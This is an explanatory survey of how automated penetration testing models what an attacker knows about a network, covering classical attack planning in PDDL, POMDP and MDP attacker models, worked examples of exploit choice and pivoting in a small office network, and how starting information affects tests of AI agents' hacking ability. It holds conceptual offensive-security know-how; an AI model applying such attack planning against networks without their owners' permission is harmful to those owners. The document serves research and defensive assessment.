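# Full and partial network knowledge in planning models and tests of AI intrusion

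## What can an intruder know about a network before starting?

Penetration testing is the practice of attacking a computer network with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a hostile intruder does. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, issued in 2008 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes assessors who imitate real attacks, often with real attackers' tools. Because this work takes time and scarce expertise, researchers have tried since the late 1990s to automate parts of it, first by computing possible attacks on a model of the network and later by training programs to attack simulated networks. Developers and public institutes now also test whether AI agents (AI systems that choose and carry out their own actions) can break into networks unaided. Anyone who builds such a model or test must decide what the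 attacker knows at the start, which ranges from almost nothing to a complete map of the network and its weaknesses.

A host is any machine on a network, such as a server, a desktop computer or a printer. Hosts run services, which are programs that answer messages from other machines. Web servers and file-sharing programs are examples. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. Many vulnerabilities are mistakes in particular versions of programs, which the maker later fixes with a patch, and others are careless settings. An exploit is a program or piece of data that takes advantage of a vulnerability, often to gain control of the host. A firewall stands between parts of a network and lets through only the traffic its rules allow. Attackers learn about hosts by running scans, in which they send messages to machines and draw conclusions from the replies. A foothold is a machine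 or account that the attacker already controls at the start. Intruders rarely reach their target directly. They use each machine they gain to reach the next, which NIST describes as a process that "leverages minimal access to gain greater access".

### Seven kinds of knowledge

Suppose, for example, that a small office has four machines. The firewall lets outsiders reach only the web server. The web server can reach two desktops behind the firewall, one at reception and one in bookkeeping. Only the bookkeeping desktop can reach the file server, which holds the payroll records. An intruder on the internet wants those records and may know some, all or none of the following.

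| Kind of knowledge | In the office | How an attacker who lacks it might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Which hosts exist | Four machines, one visible from outside | Scanning a range of addresses, or listening to traffic |
| Which host can reach which | Only the bookkeeping desktop reaches the file server | Trying connections from each machine gained |
| What runs on each host | The operating system and programs on each desktop | Interpreting the replies to scans |
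| Which weaknesses are present | An unpatched file-sharing program on the file server | Comparing versions with lists of known vulnerabilities, then attempting an exploit |
| Valid credentials | The bookkeeper's password | Searching machines already gained, or deceiving staff |
| Where the target lies | The payroll is on the file server | Looking through each machine gained |
| Whether anyone is watching | An employee reads the firewall's alerts | Often only by getting caught |

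The first two rows make up the network graph, which shows the hosts and which of them can reach which others. The third row is the host configuration, which covers a machine's operating system, software, versions, patches and protections. A network map always shows the graph, and some also show the host configurations.

Attackers acquire these kinds of knowledge by different means, and each can fail separately. A port scanner finds out which services a machine offers but, as NIST points out, does not identify vulnerabilities. A vulnerability scanner tries to identify them by matching what it finds against a database, but it often reports weaknesses that do not exist. Only an attempted exploit shows whether a weakness is real. Even the list of hosts is seldom fully accurate, because a machine that is switched off does not answer, and administrators can disguise what a machine runs. The organiser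 of a test, who built the network, can provide a map without such errors. An agent that receives the map skips scanning and avoids its errors.

Attack models differ in what they assume the intruder knows. In *Simulated Penetration Testing*, Hoffmann (2015) lists "known network graph" and "known host configurations" as separate assumptions and considers the second more practical to drop. This is because Core Security, a company whose tool plans attacks automatically, knows its customers' network graphs, but nobody can keep track of every machine's configuration when users maintain their own machines. In *Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning*, Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues (2018) likewise assume that the attacker knows the graph and which machines are the targets, but has to discover the configurations.

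In the simulator from Schwartz's *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the attacker knows only part of the network graph. It knows which parts of the network are connected but never sees the firewall rules that govern those connections, and can only infer them from whether exploits work or fail. It also starts with no information about the services on any machine. Hoffmann's models do not include attack detection, the last row of the table.

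Knowledge of a network ranges from "partial" to "full" along several dimensions, and a test organiser can reveal any one kind of information while hiding the rest. The organiser can give an agent the bookkeeper's password but no map, the whole network graph but no information about what runs on the machines, or the name of a vulnerability but not the host that has it. The usefulness of one item also depends on the others, since a password for the file server is little help to an intruder who does not know that the server exists.

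A foothold is a form of access, but it also lets an intruder learn about the network. An intruder who starts on the reception desktop can scan machines that the firewall hides from the internet. Two agents with identical briefings can therefore differ greatly in what they can find out if only one of them starts inside.

### White, grey and black boxes

Security professionals classify tests by how much the tester knows. In white-box testing the tester knows the system's inner workings, in black-box testing the tester knows nothing of them, and grey-box testing lies in between. The NIST guide of 2008 uses the three terms only for testing a single application, where white-box techniques examine the source code and black-box techniques do not. The agency's online glossary is broader. It defines *White Box Testing* as requiring "explicit and substantial knowledge" of the internal structure of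 whatever is being tested, and *focused testing*, its entry for grey-box testing, as requiring "some knowledge", without specifying which knowledge.

The 2008 guide classifies tests of whole networks by the kind of attacker the testers imitate. Testers who play an outsider receive the target addresses and no other real information. Those who play an insider start behind the firewall and know what somebody in that position, usually an ordinary employee, would know. The guide also distinguishes overt or "white hat" testing, which the organisation's IT staff know about, from covert or "black hat" testing, which they do not. These terms are easy to confuse with the box colours, but a white-hat test can also be a black-box test.

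"Grey-box", the middle term, covers the widest range of knowledge. *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024), the US General Services Administration's rules for testing its own systems, makes grey-box testing the agency's standard. Its grey-box testers receive at least a network diagram, the system's security plan, an account for each type of user, a list of administrators and the results of vulnerability scans. In the small office, that would give the intruder the network graph, a good part of the host configurations, a list of probable weaknesses and several passwords. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) uses the same term for an insider's partial knowledge, though an ordinary employee would be unlikely to have the scan results. Schwartz's simulated attacker, which knows the connections but none of the services, would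 also have to count as grey-box.

The other labels are almost as vague. The US Department of the Interior's *Penetration Testing* page describes white-box testing as testing "with knowledge and/or privileges". That definition covers both a tester who has a network map but no password and one who has a password but no map. The terms work well enough in a contract, where a list of documents follows, but a researcher who wants to compare two AI agents needs the list itself.

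Giving testers information about a system saves them time. GSA observes that most penetration tests last a few weeks, while a real attacker may spend months or years learning about a system, so the documents make up for the time testers lack. NIST's penetration-testing control, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, describes a standard method that begins with an analysis "based on full knowledge of the system". Yet the 2008 NIST guide advises that when the same people test from outside and from inside, the outside test should usually come first. Otherwise they would start it with knowledge of the network's architecture that an adversary would not have, which "would reduce the validity of the test". Full information helps testers find as many weaknesses as possible in a short time, but it keeps them from learning what an outsider could have done alone.

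### An attack as a planning problem

Planning is a branch of AI that studies how to choose actions that lead to a goal. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In the small office, it consists of the network graph, the host configurations and the machines that the attacker controls so far. An action is a step that the attacker can take. An exploit action gains control of a machine whose configuration has a given weakness, while a sensing action, such as a scan, reveals something about a machine without changing anything. The attacker's goal is to control the file server.

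Suppose the intruder has one working exploit for the web server, one for the file server, and two for desktops. Desktop exploit A works only on an older operating system, and exploit B only on a newer one. If the intruder knows the whole network map, including host configurations, and the bookkeeping desktop runs the older system, the attack is a fixed list of actions, called a plan: take the web server, take the bookkeeping desktop with exploit A, then take the file server. The intruder can write the full plan before touching the network because the attack will reveal nothing new.

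If the intruder doesn't know which of two operating systems the bookkeeping desktop runs, it faces partial observability, because it cannot tell which of two possible states the network is in. The states that an attacker thinks possible make up the attacker's belief. Some models, like that of Shmaryahu and colleagues, treat the belief only as a set of possibilities, while others attach a probability to each, such as a 70 per cent chance that the desktop runs the older system. A fixed list of three actions no longer guarantees success, so the intruder needs a policy, a rule that chooses the next action from what has happened and what the attacker has seen so far.

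Two policies suggest themselves. The cautious one scans the desktop after taking the web server and then picks the right exploit, which makes four actions every time. The bolder one tries exploit A at once and turns to exploit B if A fails. It needs three actions with probability 0.7 and four with probability 0.3, so on average

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3 actions.

If all actions take equal effort, trying an exploit without scanning is better than scanning first, because a failed exploit reveals the operating system just as well as a scan would. Not knowing the operating system then adds 0.3 of an action on average. This is an example of an information effect, which is the change in an agent's score or effort when it is told something it would otherwise have to find out, all else equal.

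However, the value of knowing what runs on a host depends on the rest of the situation, which can include whether anyone is watching. Suppose a failed exploit carries the same penalty as four scans, perhaps because it is more likely to alert a watchful employee. Trying the exploit without scanning then adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to the expected penalty, while scanning first adds only 1. Scanning first is now the better policy, and not knowing what runs on the host adds more than three times as much to the expected penalty as before.

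The number of possible states in a belief grows quickly with the number of facts the intruder doesn't know. If the intruder knows neither desktop's operating system, nor which of the two desktops can reach the file server, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. Schwartz instead counts the possible conditions of the attacker's knowledge. Each exploitable service on each machine is present, absent or still unknown to the attacker, so the number of combinations grows as 3 raised to the product of the number of services and the number of machines. With three services and the office's four machines, that is 3¹², or 531,441.

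Some of the states in a belief may also allow no successful attack, for instance because somebody has patched both desktops. An attacker with the full map sees this at once and never begins, but one without it has to take actions to find out and needs a policy that includes giving up.

In the office, a single hidden fact added about one action at most to the intruder's attack. Several researchers expect the effect in real networks to be large enough to mislead. *Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning* describes the view of the attacker under complete knowledge and certain outcomes as "overly optimistic", because the computed attack may take much less effort than a real one and may use weaknesses that real attackers would be unlikely to find. *Using Cyber Terrain in Reinforcement Learning for Penetration Testing* (2021) accepts the same tendency as a cautious, worst-case analysis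 that leans towards false alarms. A defender might tolerate false alarms, but assuming full knowledge could inflate the score in a test of how well an AI agent can break into networks. Simon and colleagues found that most work on training agents in simulated networks lets the agent see the full state.

An agent's starting information is everything it is told or given before its first action, such as a network diagram, a password or the name of a vulnerability. This raises the questions of what planning models and tests of AI agents assume the attacker knows, and how much those assumptions change the result, which may be the cost of a plan, the success rate of a policy or an AI agent's score.

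## How does classical planning find an attack on a fully known network?

The simplest planning models give the attacker a network map that includes every host's configuration, and allow each action only one outcome. Finding an attack is then a classical planning problem. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2019) describes such a problem as a search through a directed graph, whose points are states and whose arrows are actions. A plan is a path from the starting state to a state in which the attacker has reached the goal.

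This graph is too big to write out for a large network. If a state records only which machines the attacker controls, the small office with four machines has 2⁴ = 16 states, but a company with 480 machines has 2⁴⁸⁰, a 145-digit number. A planner, the program that searches for a plan, therefore builds only part of the graph. It estimates how far each state is from the goal and first explores those that seem closest. Hoffmann's planner Metric-FF, which most of the work below relies on, makes this estimate by solving an easier version of the problem in which the attacker never loses anything once gained.

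### From attack graphs to planners

Before anyone used planners to find attacks, security researchers drew attack graphs, which Phillips and Swiler introduced in 1998. An attack graph shows how single actions combine into an intrusion and what each action requires and yields. Several early programs listed every possible attack state, so their graphs grew exponentially with the number of machines and actions. A 2005 survey found that most of the algorithms had only produced graphs for networks of fewer than 20 hosts.

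*Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning* (Boddy, Gohde and colleagues, 2005) applied AI planning to the problem. The attacker is Bob, a malicious employee who wants to read a secret document. He can use software vulnerabilities as well as keys, doors and gullible colleagues. The model has 56 kinds of action, and a typical problem includes 200 to 300 facts about the building, the computers and the people. The user can ask the planner for any plan that reaches the document or for the one with the lowest risk of detection.

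The team used the planner to find weaknesses one after another. In the first plan, which has 28 steps, Bob records network traffic until Adam, the administrator, logs in to the document server. Bob then reads Adam's password from the recording and uses it to access the document. The team changed the firewall to prevent this and ran the planner again. In the next plan, Bob walks into a colleague's office and reads the document over the colleague's shoulder. After seven attacks and seven repairs, the planner found no more plans for Bob alone. When the team made Adam malicious too, the planner found two more. The nine plans had between 18 and 44 steps, and each took less than five seconds to compute.

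Adam, an innocent colleague of Bob's, performs some of the plan's 28 steps. He sits down, types a password and logs in to the server just after Bob has begun recording. A classical planner can schedule Adam's actions wherever they suit the attack. In reality, Bob would have to wait for Adam to log in, which might not happen. Boddy and colleagues acknowledge that their plans contain "no notion of uncertainty or likelihood", since a plan is either possible for the attacker or not.

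Their experts also thought the model was too small for real use and would have to grow about tenfold. A larger model takes more time and memory because the planner first makes a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects it could involve. An action that involves nine objects, with three candidates for each, has 3⁹ = 19,683 copies. Boddy and colleagues split such actions into shorter ones by hand. Even so, the time to find a plan rose from under 7 seconds with 172 objects to 157 seconds with 231, when the copies no longer fitted into the computer's memory.

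Boddy and colleagues nevertheless claim that their method performs orders of magnitude better than earlier ones. One earlier program had taken two hours to draw the attack graph for an intruder with eight exploits, a firewall and two servers. In a companion paper, *Automated Vulnerability Analysis Using AI Planning*, Harp, Gohde and colleagues (2005) claim an improvement of only one order of magnitude. Boddy and colleagues did not compare the programs directly, and the programs produced different things, since a full attack graph contains every attack and a plan contains only one.

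### An exploit as a planning action

In *Attack Planning in the Real World*, Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte (2010) modelled hackers who break in from outside through software vulnerabilities, leaving out the doors and colleagues. The three worked at Core Security, whose testing tool already contained about 700 exploits. According to Sarraute's doctoral thesis, *Automated Attack Planning* (2012), the work began with the question of how to make the tool usable with less expertise, since users had to choose among the exploits themselves.

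Like Boddy's group, they wrote their model in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation that many planners can read. A PDDL model has two files. The domain file lists the kinds of object, the facts that can be true of them and the available actions. The problem file gives the objects, starting state and goal for one case. The same domain file can therefore be used for any number of networks.

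In the small office, desktop exploit A works only on the older operating system. As a PDDL action it might look like this:

```
(:action exploit-A
  :parameters   (?source ?target - host)
  :precondition (and (controlled ?source)
                     (connected ?source ?target)
                     (has-system ?target older))
  :effect       (and (controlled ?target)
                     (increase (cost) 15)))
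```

The words with question marks are blanks that the planner fills with machines. The preconditions are the facts that must hold before the attacker can take the action: the attacker controls the source, the source can reach the target, and the target runs the older system. The effect is that the attacker also controls the target and the plan's total cost rises by 15. The cost can stand for minutes, the risk of detection or anything else the user wants the planner to keep low. As modeled, the exploit always works if the preconditions hold.

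Lucangeli Obes and colleagues used a program to generate these files. It built the actions from the requirements and results that the testing tool recorded for each exploit, and took the average running times from the company's own tests. The facts about the network came from the tool's record of the current test, which listed the machines, their operating systems and the services they ran. An exploit that works on several operating systems became several actions, so the nearly 300 exploits that work across a network became about 1,800 actions. The tool could then carry out the plan against the real network.

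On simulated networks, the planner SGPlan found an attack among 480 machines in 25 seconds. The attack required only one pivot, in which the attacker uses a compromised machine to attack another. In a separate test with 120 machines, the planners also found attacks with twenty pivots and more than sixty steps.

### Five assumptions and a shortest path

Hoffmann finds five simplifying assumptions in the Core Security model.

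| Assumption | In the office | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Known network graph | The attacker knows that the bookkeeping desktop reaches the file server | An outsider has yet to find this out |
| Known host configurations | The attacker knows which operating system each desktop runs | A user installs an update that nobody records |
| Static network | No action changes a connection or a configuration | The attacker switches off a protection so that another exploit will work |
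| Gains never lost | A machine stays under control once the attacker has taken it | An exploit crashes a machine that the attacker needs |
| Each action is one hop | An exploit needs control of one machine and yields control of one more | An exploit needs both a gained desktop and a stolen password |

Hoffmann regards the static network as a harmless simplification. Attackers only occasionally change a machine's settings to make a second exploit possible, and a modeller can represent one machine in two conditions as two machines. Work on attack graphs also commonly assumes that attackers never lose what they have gained. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues counted a planner's freedom from this assumption as an advantage of their approach. Hoffmann points out that their published model satisfies the assumption anyway, because its actions never take anything away from the attacker.

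Together, the five assumptions make the problem much easier. Connections and configurations are known and never change, so a program can check the preconditions that depend on them once, before the search, and delete every exploit that cannot work. Each remaining exploit requires only control of the source machine and gives only control of the target, so it can be treated as an arrow from one machine to the other, with a cost. If the attacker wants one particular machine, the plan with the lowest total cost is the shortest path to it.

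Suppose, for example, that the intruder already controls the office's web server, and that a new firewall rule lets the reception desktop reach the file server as well. The firewall exposes a different service to each desktop, so the last step differs in cost. With costs in minutes, the two routes are:

- through reception, 10 + 20 = 30
- through bookkeeping, 15 + 10 = 25

The second route has the lower total, 25, although its first step adds more than the first route's. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest paths, always continues from the unprocessed machine with the lowest total. It starts from reception, at 10, and records a total of 30 for the file server. It then continues from bookkeeping, at 15, finds a route to the file server with a total of 25 and replaces the 30. No remaining option has a lower total, so the search ends. The method never has to consider the attacker's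 2⁴⁸⁰ possible sets of machines in a large network, because it processes each machine only once.

The problem becomes harder when the attacker wants many machines. Routes to different targets can share a machine that the attacker has to take only once, so the plan that reaches all the targets with the least effort may not combine the least-effort path to each. Finding that plan amounts to solving the Steiner tree problem, which is to connect a given set of points using links with the lowest total weight. This is computationally hard when the number of targets can grow.

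Core Security used a general planner even though a shortest-path program would do for a single target. According to Hoffmann, an existing planner was quicker and cheaper to adopt than a new program, and the company could later add exploits with harmful side effects or attacks that involve people. The company also wanted several attacks for a human to consider, since the best plan in so crude a model is not necessarily the most relevant one. A shortest-path program would not work for Bob's attacks, because a single step can require a person in the right room, a running program and a network connection.

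### Scan first, then plan

Core Security has used classical planning commercially since 2010, with a variant of Metric-FF. *Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) classifies the method as white-box because the problem definition specifies every network component in advance. However, the company's tool starts without up-to-date host configurations.

The tool scans the whole network before planning. The scans usually leave several possible configurations for each machine, and the tool writes the most plausible one into the problem file as if it were certain. Hoffmann notes that this choice isn't based on a formal probability model. Because the planner's model leaves nothing to discover, the planner works only with exploits.

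The tool also has a success statistic for each exploit, which is the share of attempts that typically succeed on hosts with the same observable configuration. A classical planner cannot represent this probability directly, so the tool combines it with the exploit's running time into a single cost, which is higher for unreliable exploits. A quick exploit that often fails can then have the same cost as a slow one that nearly always works, and the planner cannot distinguish them. The total cost also doesn't show how likely the whole plan is to work. For example, a plan that needs five exploits to succeed, each with an independent 90 per cent chance, works only 59 per cent of the time.

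In *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (2012), Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann object that scanning first takes considerable time and causes heavy network traffic. They describe an attacker with two exploits for the same machine. Each exploit targets a different program, and neither works if a certain protection is switched on. A tool that scans first has to look for both programs. A hacker would look only for the program they planned to attack first and, if that exploit failed, would suspect the protection and probably not try the other. In a real network, with hundreds of exploits, a tool that scans first would run many unnecessary scans.

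The plan's total time does not include this effort, because the scanning finishes before the planner starts. If the tool needed five minutes to scan each of the two desktops and the file server, the 25-minute attack in the office would take 40 minutes. An outsider might not be able to copy the procedure, because the planner must be given the configuration of every machine on the route before the first exploit, and a firewall can hide the inner machines from an intruder who has not yet taken over a machine near them.

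Some uncertainty remains even after all the scans. Shmaryahu and colleagues point out that a scan may identify the operating system but not which security update is installed, and the update can determine whether an exploit works. If the tool guesses wrong, the plan contains a step that must fail, and a fixed list of actions includes no alternative. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues also warn that a plan reaches its goal only if every action succeeds, and that even well-tested exploits sometimes fail.

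A wrong guess can also make the planner miss an attack. If the most plausible configuration includes a patch that the machine lacks, the planner will not use a route that is open. A simulated attacker that plans on guesses is therefore not always stronger than a real attacker, as it would be with a true and complete map.

### A useful map for defenders

The main argument for classical planning is that it can handle networks of several hundred machines, and that a company that already maintains a collection of exploits can generate most of the model automatically. Some earlier attack-graph systems relied on vulnerability scanners, which can raise false alarms, whereas Core Security took each exploit's requirements from the exploit itself. Researchers are still looking for easier ways to obtain such models. *CVE2AP* (2026), for instance, uses large language models to write attack paths in PDDL.

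The way customers use the plans also makes the assumption of full knowledge easier to defend. Hoffmann reports that the plans are mainly useful for showing security staff where to look in a system too large to inspect by hand. A network's owner has good reason to use everything they know about it, and a route that only an insider could plan may still be worth closing. Hoffmann, who advised Core Security, had been told that customers liked the product so much that the company was reluctant to pay for a more accurate one. This is second-hand evidence that the product sold well, but it is weak evidence that real attackers would choose the same routes.

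Because of this doubt, Shmaryahu and colleagues call the method too optimistic about the attacker, and Sarraute concedes in his thesis that classical planning ignores the incomplete knowledge characteristic of hacking. The error matters when a defender has little time, because staff who spend a week closing a route that no outsider would find have a week less for the routes that outsiders do find. Speicher and colleagues add that the person who builds the model often lacks complete knowledge of the network too.

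The all-knowing attacker is also not a true worst case, because the model contains only the weaknesses that somebody has put into it. If Metric-FF searches exhaustively and finds no plan, none exists in the model, but Hoffmann warns against taking this as proof that the network is safe. An intruder who knows little about the network can still break in through an unknown vulnerability.

Lucangeli Obes and colleagues left incomplete knowledge to future work and suggested two approaches. In the first, a second program above the planner would guess a missing fact, such as a machine's operating system, request a plan based on that guess, and then test the plan on the real network. In the second, each action would have several possible outcomes, each with a probability. Hoffmann and others later developed this idea into MDP and POMDP models.

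## What changes when the attacker must reason with probabilities?

An exploit that fails on a machine will usually fail again if the attacker repeats it, because the machine's configuration determines the result and has not changed. *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013; first presented at a workshop in 2011) bases its model on this observation. In the model, every exploit either works or doesn't on a given configuration, so the attacker's uncertainty is about the configuration. The paper therefore treats an attack as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the attacker must infer a hidden state from what it observes. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action.

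### The parts of a POMDP

A POMDP has seven parts, usually written as a tuple ⟨S, A, Ω, T, Z, r, b₀⟩.

| Part | Meaning | In an attack on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states | The machine's possible configurations, "controlled" and "given up" |
| A | The actions | Scans, exploits and giving up |
| Ω | The possible observations | A port is open or closed, an exploit worked or failed |
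| T(s, a, s′) | The probability that action a leads from state s to state s′ | 0 or 1 |
| Z(s′, a, o) | The probability of observing o when action a has led to s′ | 0 or 1 |
| r(s, a, s′) | The reward for that step | The value of a newly gained machine, minus the cost of the action |
| b₀ | The initial belief | The probability of each configuration before the attack begins |

In general, T and Z can contain any probabilities. Here the configuration determines the result of every scan and exploit, so T and Z contain only zeros and ones, and all the uncertainty is in b₀.

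After each action the attacker revises its belief using Bayes' rule. If the attacker held belief b, took action a and observed o, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b).

The sum is the probability that the action has led to s′. Multiplying by Z weights this by how likely the observation is in that state, and dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new beliefs add up to 1. When T and Z are all zeros and ones, the attacker rules out every state that contradicts the observation and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

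Sarraute and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that has eight equally likely configurations, each with probability 1/8. If a port scan finds a certain port open, that rules out two configurations, and the other six have probability 1/6 each. A failed exploit also gives the attacker information, but less. If the attacker instead starts with an exploit that works on only one of the eight, its failure leaves seven, with probability 1/7 each.

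The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. If V(b) is that reward when the attacker starts from belief b, then

V(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ],

where r(b, a) is the average immediate reward of action a and b′ is the belief that follows from a and o. Giving up is worth 0, so the attacker continues only as long as some other action promises more than that.

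### Two exploits and a hidden protection

In their 2012 paper, Sarraute and colleagues work through an example with two exploits, A and B, which target different programs but fail against the same protection. Each program can be missing, patched or vulnerable, and the protection can be on or off, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations. The model adds one state for a machine under the attacker's control and one for an attack that is over, for a total of 20 states. The attacker can try either exploit, scan for either program, or give up. Gaining control adds 100 to the attacker's reward, and every scan or exploit subtracts 10.

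Suppose that a scan has found the port of program A open, so the program is there. Exploit B then works with a probability of about 20 per cent, and trying it is worth

0.2 × 100 − 10 = +10.

If the attacker first tries A and it fails, the probability that B works falls to about 5 per cent. Trying B is now worth

0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5,

so the attacker stops, or turns to some other attack that the protection doesn't block.

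The two programs are unrelated, so A's failure counts against B only because the protection is a likely reason for it. The paper does not break down the two percentages, but these numbers would produce both. Of 100 such machines, 75 have the protection on. On the other 25, each program works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other, so A and B each work on 20 machines. If A fails, the target is one of the remaining 80 machines, 75 with the protection and 5 without it. B works on 4 of those 5, so its chance of working is 4 in 80, or 5 per cent.

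A fixed plan cannot behave like this, because whether exploit B is worth trying depends on what the attacker has seen. Suppose exploit A is more reliable than B, and a quick scan can show the attacker whether program A is present. If it is, the attacker should try exploit A and stop if it fails. If program A is missing, the attacker has learnt nothing about the protection, so B is still worth trying. A fixed plan must either include B or leave it out, and each choice is wrong in one of the two cases.

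Core Security's classical planner would do even worse on this machine, because it considers only the most likely configuration, in which the protection is on. Unless a scan could detect the protection, the planner would find no attack on a machine that a real attacker has a fair chance of compromising.

POMDP policies also use scans sparingly. In an example from the workshop paper, the attacker has four exploits, two of them for web servers, and the target most probably runs Windows. The attacker first checks whether the web server's port is open. If it is, the attacker launches the Windows exploit without first identifying the operating system, because the benefit of knowing it would not justify the scan. If that exploit fails, the attacker tries the other web-server exploit before scanning for a different program.

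### Where does the initial belief come from?

Sarraute and colleagues assume that a company tests its network regularly and that the last test established every machine's configuration exactly. What the attacker doesn't know is which updates users have installed since. Each day a program keeps its version, moves to the next one or jumps to the latest, with fixed probabilities. If v₀ lists the probabilities of the versions at the last test and the matrix U contains the daily probabilities of change, the probabilities after t days are

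vₜ = Uᵗ v₀.

For example, if there is a 4.5 per cent chance each day that somebody switches the protection on, and nobody ever switches it off, the chance that it is still off after 30 days is 0.955³⁰, or about 25 per cent. The 2012 model also excludes combinations of programs that cannot run together.

The attacker's uncertainty first grows with time since the last test, then shrinks. In the workshop paper's experiments, the solver took longer as that time increased, but then became faster again. After long enough, most programs have probably reached their latest version, so the attacker can again be fairly sure of the configurations.

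This attacker is a returning tester who knows the network graph, the firewall rules and last month's configurations, none of which an intruder on the internet knows. Hoffmann writes that the initial belief should ideally capture what different kinds of real hackers know, and that how to obtain it is "still wide open". He suggests deriving it from the results of common scanning programs. Shmaryahu and colleagues did something similar for a comparison POMDP, setting the probability of each configuration by how often it occurred in scans of the same part of a real network. Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni (2020), in *POMDP + Information-Decay*, made every value equally likely, which is easier but treats a rare operating system as though it were as common as Windows.

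The choice affects what the attacker does. If the protection were on in only 50 of the 100 machines and everything else stayed the same, B would still have a 13 per cent chance of working after A had failed. Trying B would be worth about +3, so the attacker would carry on. It would also carry on under the original belief if control of the machine were worth 250 instead of 100, since 0.05 × 250 − 10 = +2.5.

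Shmaryahu and colleagues object to both inputs. They call the update model crude and say people find it notoriously hard to put numbers on the importance of the machines in a network. A security team that gets the numbers wrong may prepare for the wrong attack. They concede that the rewards, which they had to invent, are the weakest part of their own POMDP. Hoffmann proposes instead giving each kind of attacker a budget and looking for the policy most likely to succeed within it. This removes the need for rewards, but someone still has to choose the budgets.

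### Splitting the network into single machines

The POMDP becomes unmanageable once the network has more than a few machines. In the simplest experiment in the workshop paper, every machine has a known operating system and one program to attack, so it can be in one of three conditions. A network of M machines then has 3ᴹ states. With eight machines, the model had 6,562 states and its file took up 71 megabytes. The solver ran out of memory while reading it.

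The solver, SARSOP, was among the best available. It has to approximate V(b) because probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs. It works out the value at selected beliefs and uses those values to estimate the rest. This worked well for an attack from one machine on one other. When the last test was 10 or 20 days earlier, the team could increase the number of exploits to 50 without reaching a limit.

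The 2012 paper therefore uses POMDPs only for single machines and combines the results. Its algorithm treats the network as a set of subnetworks, groups of machines that can all reach one another, with firewalls between the groups. It has four levels:

1. **The whole network.** The algorithm cuts the network at the subnetworks that every attack on the machines behind them must pass through. It starts with the most distant pieces and adds the value of each to the reward for taking the subnetwork that leads there. In the small office, the value of the desktops and the file server would become an extra reward for taking the web server.
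2. **One piece.** If several routes lead to a valuable subnetwork, the algorithm evaluates each route and keeps the best. It then adds up the values for all the valuable subnetworks without counting any reward twice.
3. **One subnetwork.** The algorithm decides which machine to attack first through the firewall. Once the attacker controls that machine, the firewall no longer protects the others in the group.
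4. **One machine.** The algorithm builds a POMDP for the machine, solves it and stores the answer in case the same problem comes up again.

The first level introduces no errors, but the second and third levels do. Two good routes may share a machine, and the algorithm then counts the effort of taking that machine twice. It also commits the attacker to one machine in a subnetwork, when it might be better to try the most promising exploit on every machine first. Both errors make the algorithm underestimate how valuable the attack could be, so the result for the network is not an overestimate as long as the single-machine solutions aren't.

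Sarraute and colleagues tested the algorithm on a network layout that Core Security used for its own industrial testing. For networks of up to six machines, they could also solve the full POMDP. The attacks from the decomposition were worth 1.96 per cent less than those from the full solution on average, and 14.1 per cent less in the worst case, which had six machines and seven exploits. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, the algorithm always finished in under 37 seconds.

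The small loss and the large network come from separate experiments. Nobody can solve the full POMDP for 100 machines, so the loss at that size is unknown. In smaller networks, it grew with the number of machines, from nothing measurable for one to an average of 4.37 per cent for six. Both methods also assume that users update their machines independently. If an administrator patches all the desktops in an office on the same evening, an attacker who finds one patched should expect the rest to be patched too. The workshop paper acknowledges such connections, but an algorithm that solves each machine separately cannot use them, and the reported loss doesn't include the effect of ignoring them.

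*POMDPs Make Better Hackers* does not compare POMDPs with Core Security's scan-first tool, although its title suggests that comparison. Sarraute and colleagues call it an important open question and their next step. Nobody appears to have published the result. Hoffmann's 2015 overview reports none. Shmaryahu and colleagues compare POMDP policies with contingent plans, which branch on observations but use no probabilities, and Schwartz and colleagues compare different POMDP attackers with one another. The case against scanning first therefore still rests on worked examples. They show convincingly that some scans are a waste, but not how much time a POMDP would save on a real network or whether it would find different weaknesses.

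### MDPs and the apply-once rule

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a POMDP without the hidden state. Actions can have several outcomes, but the attacker always sees which state it has reached. Hoffmann proposes MDPs as a middle ground between classical planning and POMDPs. To turn the POMDP into an MDP, the modeller deletes the configurations and the scans and gives each exploit a fixed probability of success. That probability is the chance, under the initial belief, that the target has the configuration the exploit needs. The state then records only which machines the attacker controls.

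An MDP's great advantage is that it can use Core Security's existing success statistics directly as probabilities. But those statistics are only available after scanning, so the attacker still has to scan.

An MDP attacker learns nothing about a machine from a failed exploit. In the example above, exploits A and B each work with probability 20 per cent, and in the MDP both probabilities stay the same after A fails. The attacker can therefore keep trying A. After ten attempts, the chance of success in the model is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent, and with unlimited attempts success is certain. In reality, if the machine lacks the weakness that A exploits, every attempt will fail.

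Hoffmann's remedy is to let the attacker try each exploit only once on each machine. The table shows each model's results for the two exploits, along with what would really happen, calculated from the 100 machines described earlier.

| Model | Best policy in the model | Predicted success | Actual success | Predicted reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP, unlimited attempts | Repeat A until it works | 100% | 20% | +50 | Falls without limit |
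| MDP, each exploit once | Try A, then B if A fails | 36% | 24% | +18 | +6 |
| POMDP | Try A, then give up | 20% | 20% | +10 | +10 |

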